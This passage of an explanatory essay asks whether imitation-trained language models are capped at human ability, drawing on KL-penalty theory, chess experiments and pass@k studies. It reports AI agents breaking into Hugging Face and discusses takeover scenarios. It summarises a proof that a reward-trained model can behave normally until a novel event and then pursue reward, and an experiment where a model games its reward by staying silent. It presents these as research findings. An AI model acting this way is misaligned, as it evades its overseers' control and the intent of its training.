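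The speed is more of a guess. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post that collects such estimates, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as expecting perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at ten or more times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Those copies would be superintelligent, so the forecast is relevant here only as an estimate of what the hardware might support. A model that needed long reasoning or many attempts to match an expert would use more computation per task, so the same chips would support fewer workers.

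Waiting for experiments greatly reduces the copy's speed advantage. Suppose one of the five years is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up. The copy does the other four years of work in 800 hours, or about 33 days, but the project still takes 13 months. That is less than five times as fast as a person, and adding copies cannot shorten the year of experiments.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a stronger version of this point about AI research, where the copies would compete with experiments for the same chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, and a digital researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the magazine concludes that a laboratory should run no copies at all. This is a serious objection to the idea that human-level copies would quickly build something much smarter than themselves. It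 applies less to activities that need few experiments, such as searching software for security flaws or defrauding large numbers of people, where each attempt takes few resources and the result comes back quickly.

In July 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* presents the break-in as something experts had not expected for decades, if ever. Human hackers regularly break into companies, so a ceiling at human ability would not rule out such an incident. But the break-in alone is not enough to determine how skilled the individual agents were, or how much their numbers and speed contributed. Takeover scenarios also require lasting control over a society, which would take far more than one successful intrusion. The incident does not refute Cohen and Hutter either, because OpenAI had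 trained its agents with rewards as well as by imitation.

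## Mathematical results on how far rewards can move a pretrained model

Researchers can study the elicitation claim mathematically. Reward training often rewards a model for high-scoring outputs and penalizes it for moving away from the base model. A formula gives the best possible result under this objective, and theorems describe how much work it takes to reach that result.

### The best model under a penalty

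The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained model, takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its base probability, and averages the results. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and large if the trained model often gives answers that the base model would almost never give. Training then tries to maximise

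average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving away. For each prompt, one set of probabilities does this best:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. The quantity to be maximised equals a constant minus β times the model's divergence from this ideal, and since a divergence is never negative, no other model can score higher. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief, which the reward updates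 as evidence would. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from a verifier, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, though PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms, only approximate it.

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Since exp(1 ÷ 0.1) is about 22,026, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 22,026. If the base model is right one time in 100, its odds rise from 1:99 to 22,026:99, a probability of about 99.6%. If it is right one time in a million, the probability rises to only about 2%, and if it is never right, the probability stays at zero.

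The one-in-a-million answer gains so little because making it certain would create a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and so a penalty of 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1. Making the one-in-100 answer certain would bring a penalty of only 0.46.

However, a developer can raise the 2% to 99.8% by halving β to 0.05. Training a second time at β = 0.1, with the trained model as the new base model, has exactly the same effect. Training could not raise a probability of zero, but standard language models give every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, the limit is that some answers are too improbable for training to find.

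### Finding the answer

The formula describes the result of successful training, but not how long the model takes to find answers that earn a reward. In the simplest algorithms, an answer that earns no reward leaves the weights unchanged, so the model learns nothing about a problem until it happens to solve it. If its chance of solving the problem is one in 100, the first success takes about 100 samples on average, and if the chance is one in a million, it takes about a million. Lowering β doesn't reduce that number.

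*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this difficulty with a coverage coefficient, C. C is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of an answer's probability under the ideal trained model to its probability under the base model. It is about 100 for the one-in-100 answer and about 998,000 for the one-in-a-million answer with β at 0.05. A low C means the base model already produces good answers fairly often.

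Their main theorem concerns algorithms that learn about a model only by sampling from it. It assumes that the largest reward is 1 and that training can only reweight the base model's answers according to *d* fixed features. Any algorithm that works on every such problem with a coverage coefficient up to C must either check at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples of at least

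constant × min{C, exp(1 ÷ 2β), exp(β²*d* ÷ 2)}.

In the proof, an algorithm has to find one good answer among a huge number of others. It can sample from the base model until the answer turns up, which takes about C attempts, or search blindly through possible weight settings, which takes a number of attempts exponential in *d*.

An algorithm can't avoid drawing many samples, but it doesn't have to check them all. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that submits an answer for checking only if its features differ enough from those of answers already checked. The number of checks then doesn't depend on C. This would help a developer whose verifier is slow or expensive, such as a human expert.

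The base model's coverage comes from pretraining. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling (drawing N answers and keeping the best) to succeed. It also proves that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than it reduces the average prediction penalty. In a test on graph problems, however, the model's fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse.

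Chen and colleagues assume that the source of the training data produces good answers reasonably often, and they see "little hope" for prediction otherwise. A base model can also cover new combinations of familiar steps, so this assumption does not necessarily imply an imitation ceiling. They note that researchers think reward-training algorithms such as GRPO also need some form of coverage, but its role there is less well understood than in best-of-N.

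### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the family of training algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. It assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, N tokens long, with *k* possible tokens at each position. A verifier gives a reward of 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training changes only the model's last layer. The paper also assumes that some choice of weights would score the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin γ whenever the answer so far is correct.

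Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α. To raise this to 1 − ε, a policy gradient method needs about

(1/α + 1/ε) ÷ γ²

reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. If α is 1 in 100 and ε is 0.05, the sum in brackets is 120, and if α is one in a million, it is just over a million. This is manageable as long as α shrinks no faster than a fixed power of N as answers get longer, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe such problems as being on the base model's support. If the base model does no better than random guessing, α is about 1 in *k*^N, and the cost grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

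This creates a barrier for the model's average performance. If a base model has a fair chance of answering correctly on 99% of prompts and can only guess on the other 1%, training can bring the error rate down to about 1% with few checks, but getting well below that may take around *k*^N checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no other algorithm with the same access does substantially better. A better pretraining method would not remove the barrier either. If there are too few pretraining examples for the base model to reach a given error rate by itself, then on some tasks it can do no better than guess on the prompts that later training would have to fix.

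The barrier also appeared in a small simulation with answers 128 tokens long. The base model's probability of answering correctly was below one in a trillion on 4 of 32 groups of prompts. It was still below that level on all four after 4,000 updates of training on whole-answer rewards.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, and from its base version. The trained model did better overall, but each model failed some problems on all 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence, because a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still have about a 94% chance of failing all 64.

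### Rewarding steps and showing the current state

A verifier that checks only the finished answer gives no credit for being nearly right. In Byrnes's twenty-step problem, a base model with a 10% chance at each step would need about 10²⁰ attempts. If the verifier checked each step and let the model retry it before going on, the model would need about ten attempts per step, or 200 in total. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove more generally that with step-by-step rewards, the worst-case number of checks depends on N × *k* instead of *k*^N. In their simulation, step-by-step rewards also raised the average probability on the four groups of prompts where whole-answer rewards had not.

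Their verifier, however, checks whether each partial answer is the beginning of the correct one. Nobody has such a verifier for an unsolved research problem. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate step rewards efficiently.

Foster and colleagues show that rewards for complete answers can sometimes be enough. An ideal model that makes each token at most twice as probable as the base model does can still make a whole answer of H tokens up to 2^H times as probable. The amount of sampling their algorithm needs depends on the ratio for single tokens. The algorithm requires the ideal model to have, token by token, the same simple linear form as the models being trained, and real tasks may not meet this condition.

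*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) proposes showing the model a Markov state, which is a description of the present situation that includes everything relevant to the next decision. In Sudoku, it is the current grid, regardless of the order in which the player filled it in. A language model normally works from the original problem and a growing list of its own moves, so it must learn that many different lists lead to the same grid. With two possible moves at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible lists.

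Yuan and Xie first tried this on a simulated lock with ten positions, where a wrong move sends the player back to the start. A small network given the player's current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. A network given only the player's past moves had not learned it after 800,000.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three kinds of puzzle: Sudoku, Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse) and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs). Without explicit states, it solved over 90% of the Sudoku puzzles but only about 2% of the Sokoban puzzles and under 1% of the Futoshiki puzzles. With explicit states, it solved 97% of the Sudoku, 76% of the Sokoban and 75% of the Futoshiki puzzles. The share of Futoshiki puzzles with at least one success in 128 attempts rose from 11% before reward training to 85% after it, so training did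 more than make the model reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

A mathematical argument supports these results. For a model that works from lists of moves, the bound on the error depends on how well training covers the possible lists, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the task. For a model that works from Markov states, the bound depends on how well training covers the possible states, which may be far fewer, but it also includes a term for mistakes in predicting the next state. The argument assumes that each move has only one possible result.

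The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit for current reasoning models. Yuan and Xie made their models output each move without written reasoning, because the original model often worked out future board positions itself when it could reason. The puzzles also have obvious states. Yuan and Xie suggest that the current version of a program could serve as the state in coding, and the list of lemmas proved so far could do so in mathematics. A complete state is harder to define for starting a company or developing a new scientific theory.

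### From worst cases to actual models

A worst-case theorem proves that hard problems exist, but it doesn't show how many of the problems people care about are hard in this way. The problem in Foster and colleagues' proof has a single prompt, so the algorithm has no easier problems to practise on. In real training, success on easy problems may make the model better at harder ones. Real training also usually changes the whole network, including the features that these theorems hold fixed.

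The assumption of one correct answer also matters, because a theorem may have many proofs and a program can usually be written in many ways. If a base model gives each of a million correct programs a probability of one in a billion, its total chance of success is one in 1,000, so sampling will find a correct program in about 1,000 tries on average.

Some of the assumptions favor the learner, however. The verifier in these theorems never misjudges the answer, but real verifiers sometimes accept wrong ones. The margin condition also guarantees that suitable weights exist, while in practice a particular network may be unable to represent the right answer.

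The theorems therefore support a limited version of the elicitation claim, in which training on whole-answer rewards is very inefficient where the base model almost never succeeds. Finding out how often real models reach this limit requires comparing their pass@k before and after reward training. None of the formulas includes human ability. A base model may almost never complete a long task that any accountant can do, yet have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof that mathematicians have failed to find. Reward training could then make it reliable at finding the proof long before it helped with the accountant's task.

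### Whether the penalty keeps behaviour human

The KL penalty might also help a model trained with rewards keep some of the safety of a faithful imitator. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection may fail when the base model has only learned to approximate the people it imitates.

Their reason is that an imitator cannot rule out everything that people would never do. Suppose people would never take some action, but the imitator is unsure and gives it a probability of one in 22,026. A trained model that always takes the action has a divergence of only 10 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from people. Keeping a model close to the imitator therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays close to people.

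Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which favours short explanations. One possible hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. No past data can count against this hypothesis, and it is short if the event and the goal are simple to describe, so the imitator must give it some weight. A model trained for reward can then wait for the event and follow a nearly optimal policy while diverging little from the imitator, even if no human would ever behave that way. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

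Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. It played a teacher talking to a student, and earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. They limited the total divergence from the base model over a conversation to 10 or 20. The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral, which earned half marks. Most of the divergence came at the start, since the base model also predicts more silence once a conversation has fallen silent. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would go this way. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it picked the original model's over the trained models' about 85% to 89% of the time.

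The experiment depended on a poor measure of reward, and a silent teacher is far from catastrophic. The experiment also didn't test the theory's claim that policies earning nearly the most reward are simple. But it shows that a model can stay within a fairly tight limit on divergence and still behave in ways its human sources almost never would. This weakens any attempt to extend Cohen and Hutter's argument about faithful imitators to models trained with rewards.

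Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy based on a pessimistic imitator from earlier work, which asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do. With high probability, the set includes the true model of the person, and the imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. In that case, a trained model that stays within a given divergence of the imitator must stay at least as close to the actual person, and it cannot do anything the person would never do.

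The theorem allows the trained model to earn more reward than the person, and Cohen and colleagues expect the method to permit "decently-superhuman performance", though probably not as good as a less restricted system could achieve. Requests for help become rarer over time, but a person has to be available to answer them. The biggest obstacle is that the pessimistic imitator can't be computed exactly, and nobody knows how to build a practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing several models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

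## Experiments with models trained on weaker players and partial experts

To test the prediction claim, researchers need a model trained only to predict what people of known skill do. Chess is convenient because amateurs have played vast numbers of recorded games online, and every player has a rating.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on about a billion chess games from Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, about the rating of an average player. Each game was a string of characters recording the moves and the result, and the models learned to predict the next character. They were never given the rules, a picture of the board, the players' ratings or any reward for winning.

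Each model then played 300 games against three weakened versions of Stockfish, a chess program. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the model capped at 1000. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the points in their games. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

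The idea came from Maia 1, an older program that had learned to imitate players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently played at about 1500. Zhang and Malach (2024) explain this in *Transcendence*, a shorter account of the work.

### Why temperature matters

The chess models beat the players they learned from only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the model's probabilities before a program picks an output. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely option more probable, and at temperature zero the program always picks it.

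Suppose a crowd of players plays the best move in some position 40% of the time, and each of two bad moves 30% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and the best move's share rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.34, or about 47%. At temperature 0, the model always plays the best move.

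Now suppose many of the players fall for the same trap, so that as a group they play one blunder 45% of the time, the best move 35% and a third move 20%.

| Temperature | Best move, scattered errors | Best move, shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 34% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling from a model at a low temperature works like taking a majority vote among the people who produced its training data. It removes mistakes that people make in different ways, but when most people make the same mistake, the model makes it consistently.

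Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot beat its best source if every source is equally likely to have produced each example. Its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. In that setting, the prediction claim is correct for a perfect imitator. They also prove that if a model beats its best source by always choosing the most likely answer, it also does so at any sufficiently low temperature. This can happen even with a single source. If a player knows the best move but sometimes picks one at random, a low-temperature copy avoids the random moves.

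A model at temperature zero was still trained purely on prediction, and changing the temperature gives it no new information about chess, even if it is arguably no longer imitating anyone. Anyone who relies on the imitation ceiling for safety would need that ceiling to hold when the temperature changes.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at how the gain arises within a game. The model capped at 1000 chose the move Stockfish rated best 22.6% of the time at temperature 1, 25.1% at 0.75 and 29.6% at 0.001. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose much less, from 37.8% to 38.8% and then 40.0%. But in some positions, the lowest temperature improved that chance by more than five percentage points. This fits the way weak players usually lose, by playing reasonably for most of a game and then making one serious blunder.

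To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occur often. The choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500- and 2000-rated players isn't just random mistakes. Presumably the stronger amateurs share more of their weaknesses, so a vote can't correct them. This explanation is plausible but not well established, because it rests on three models and a measure that leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

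### Combining what different people know

Chess players are all attempting the same task. Writers also differ in which subjects they know, and this gives an imitator other ways to exceed them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

- Skill denoising averages out independent mistakes, as in the chess experiment.
- Skill selection means giving the answer of whoever knows the subject.
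- Skill generalization means combining facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

They tested these on a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and other things. They kept the structure of a real graph but replaced its names with fictional ones, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. They then created simulated experts, each of whom believed some true facts and some false ones, and had them write simple sentences about their beliefs. They trained language models on these sentences and had the models complete facts from the true graph.

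In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. A small model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

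Selection works only if people write more about what they know. Their errors don't have to be independent. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the other's. Each would score 55% on an exam divided equally between the fields. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field and 20% of the text in the other's, a model trained on that text would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the time in both fields, even at temperature 1. It would outscore both people on the whole exam but would still score lower than the lawyer on law. The proof about faithful imitators does not apply here, because it assumes that each source is equally likely to have written about every question.

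Abreu and colleagues divided their graph into 5,000 areas of expertise. They found that a model could become nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts with different specialities. Accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. But even the experts who strayed most in this test were five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew completely as one from an area they knew nothing about, and people on the internet may be less selective.

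Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows who that town's mayor is. The model has to name the mayor of the composer's birthplace, which neither expert could do alone. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on the separate facts, along with up to 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge. Guessing based on which names and relations often occur together got 20%.

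More two-step examples steadily improved the results. Wording the separate facts in more varied ways raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact (the town, in this example) before answering helped most, raising accuracy above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because some expert knew each fact the model writes down.

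An imitator's ability therefore depends on the kind of text it learns from as well as the amount. Averaging works only if people make different mistakes. Pooling expertise requires specialists who mostly write about their own subjects, and combining that expertise also requires many examples of facts being combined. Internet text meets all these conditions to some extent, but it also contains widespread misconceptions, which none of these mechanisms reliably removes.

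### People and models at the same prediction task

Language models are already better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by current standards, beat every participant. Practice made little difference: the seven people who made more than 500 guesses all scored between 26% and 32%. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliar word fragments may account for part of it.

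Superior memory probably explains much of the rest. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) attributes such predictions to knowledge of billions of training examples and perfect access to the preceding text. This is a problem for psychologists who use language models to estimate which words a reader expects, because the models' memory may far exceed the reader's (*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, 2025). *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

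GPT-Neo-125M is nonetheless far worse than people at most things people use language for. Models become better than people at predicting tokens long before they become better at writing good essays or solving hard problems.

Predicting the results of experiments is closer to a skill that people value. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to simulate participants' responses under each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Its predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, even for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, but it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. On another 606 effects from very large studies,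 it was less accurate but still comparable to pooled expert forecasts. Pooling averages out individual errors, so GPT-4 was probably better than a typical forecaster. But it only matched the crowd, roughly as one would expect of a model that works by averaging people's knowledge.

In two other fields, models have predicted research results better than experts. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that language models correctly predicted the results of 81% of neuroscience studies, compared with 63% for human neuroscientists. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was given additional training on past research results and then outperformed human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work. The model also handled unpublished ideas, although the paper could not rule out that it relied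 on superficial clues.

Both models and human experts have done worse on newer tests in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions about experimental results from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%, so some models were slightly ahead. But the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated a result. A scientist deciding which experiments to skip would therefore do better to rely on the experts, despite the similar averages.

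In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five leading models to predict how proposed changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the 269 changes analysed. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. GPT-6 Astra was right about the direction 76% of the time. All five models underestimated large changes in score. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether the models are better than experienced engineers.

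These studies are also weaker evidence about imitation than the chess experiment, because GPT-4 had further training on people's preferences and the models of 2026 have had extensive reward training. Claude Opus 5.5 also did better in the test by Bansal and colleagues when it could reason for longer, so what it learned from text does not explain its whole performance.

### Better than each person, but not than all of them

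A model trained only by imitation can far outperform the individuals it learned from, provided their weaknesses differ. In chess, the model trained on players capped at a rating of 1000 gained about 500 points over them, the one trained on players capped at 1300 gained about 200, and the one trained on players capped at 1500 gained nothing. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that imitating grandmasters would produce a player far above all of them, as self-play did.

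The ways of exceeding people also differ in how far they can go beyond what people have written. Averaging picks out an answer that many people already give, and selection finds one that somebody gives. Only generalization produces an answer that nobody gave, and in the experiment the model already had every fact it needed. Combining known facts could still produce real discoveries. One paper might report that a drug blocks a certain protein, and another, in a different field, that the protein drives a disease. If nobody had read both, a model that connected them would have found a possible treatment using only facts that people had written down.

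These experiments don't show that a model can discover a new fact or invent a new method. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their chess result as evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

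## Sampling experiments that find reward training mostly elicits

The theorems on coverage don't show how often real models encounter problems that reward training can't teach them to solve. To find out, researchers sample many answers from a base model and from its reward-trained version, then compare their pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In the best-known experiments, the trained version hardly ever solved a problem that the base model repeatedly failed.

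### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Pass@k is the average of this figure over all the problems in a test. An average can hide opposite changes on different problems, as an invented test with only two problems shows:

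| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 2% | 60% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the trained model does 20 times as well. But it never solves B, so its average can't rise above 50% however often it tries, and the base model overtakes it at 48 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the crossing curves in real experiments this way. Reward training maximises the average reward, so a large gain on some problems can outweigh a complete loss on others.

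### The comparison by Yue and colleagues

The best-known experiments are by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In mathematics, they compared base models from two open families, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with reward-trained versions of the same models. Other researchers had trained those versions on school and competition problems, using GRPO and rewarding only correct final answers. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition. Yue and colleagues also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. In those two areas, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning, because reward training tends to be unstable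 on raw base models.

In all three areas, the trained model solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base model caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook it. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem (*k* = 128). On the AIME, two other trained models led their base models by nearly 30 points on a single attempt but ended up behind as the number of attempts increased.

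Longer training lowered pass@256 further. On competition problems that Yue and colleagues had kept out of the training set, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. But when they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The largest lead was 1.2 points, or about six problems. The results are better evidence that training added almost nothing to the range of problems the model could solve than that training always narrows that range.

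The trained models also solved almost no problems that the models they were trained from had missed. On the AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction penalty per token, so a perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1. On two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable as the base model's more predictable ones. They concluded that the base model was already likely to produce such solutions.

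This is the weakest part of their case. It rests on only two problems, and an average over a long text can hide a few decisive steps. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 1% to each of five tokens in a 1,000-token solution. The solution's perplexity is only about 2% higher than if those five tokens were certain, but the base model is ten billion times less likely to write it.

In contrast, a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it learned by imitating that much stronger model's written reasoning, stayed clearly above its base model as *k* grew. Yue and colleagues infer that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns that the student lacked. So in these experiments, imitation expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while reward training did not. But DeepSeek made R1 by using reward training on a much larger base model, so it remains unclear where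 the new patterns originally came from.

Trained models usually give less varied answers, which might explain why extra attempts help them less. Yue and colleagues raised one trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large *k*. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little without reversing the result. Training also didn't bring out everything the base model could do with many attempts. With all six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on the held-out competition problems.

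Their explanation starts from a difference between language and Go. A Go program can begin with random moves and still win some games against itself, but a model that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct solution. A language model earns rewards only because pretraining has taught it to write sensible text. Most departures from that text are nonsense and earn nothing, so training pushes the model back towards what it already tends to write.

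### Training with worthless rewards

If reward training mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

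| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. Under random rewards, clipping tends to favour whatever the model already does often. This model often reasoned by writing code without running it, and its answers were more accurate when it wrote code. With worthless rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

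The effect often failed to appear in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that random and incorrect rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. It also found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wording placed around each question, sharply lowered the base model's scores. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from overcoming a poor starting format. Changing the wording can produce much of this gain without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

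Another possible cause is that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark the model had not seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that worthless rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers.

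Memorisation doesn't seem to fully explain why worthless rewards can help. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a theoretical model of how they can help even without contamination, and find that making a language model more confident is not enough by itself to improve it. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

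*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo 2 on random tokens instead of mathematics problems, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. The training contained no problems and no indication of what a correct answer looks like, so it can hardly have taught the model mathematics. The result also shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen.

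These experiments are good evidence that a benchmark score can rise by tens of points without any new ability, but weaker evidence about what correct rewards can do. The contamination tests suggest that correct rewards improve performance on problems the model hasn't memorised, though this improvement might also come from better use of existing skills.

### Changing what the model learned first

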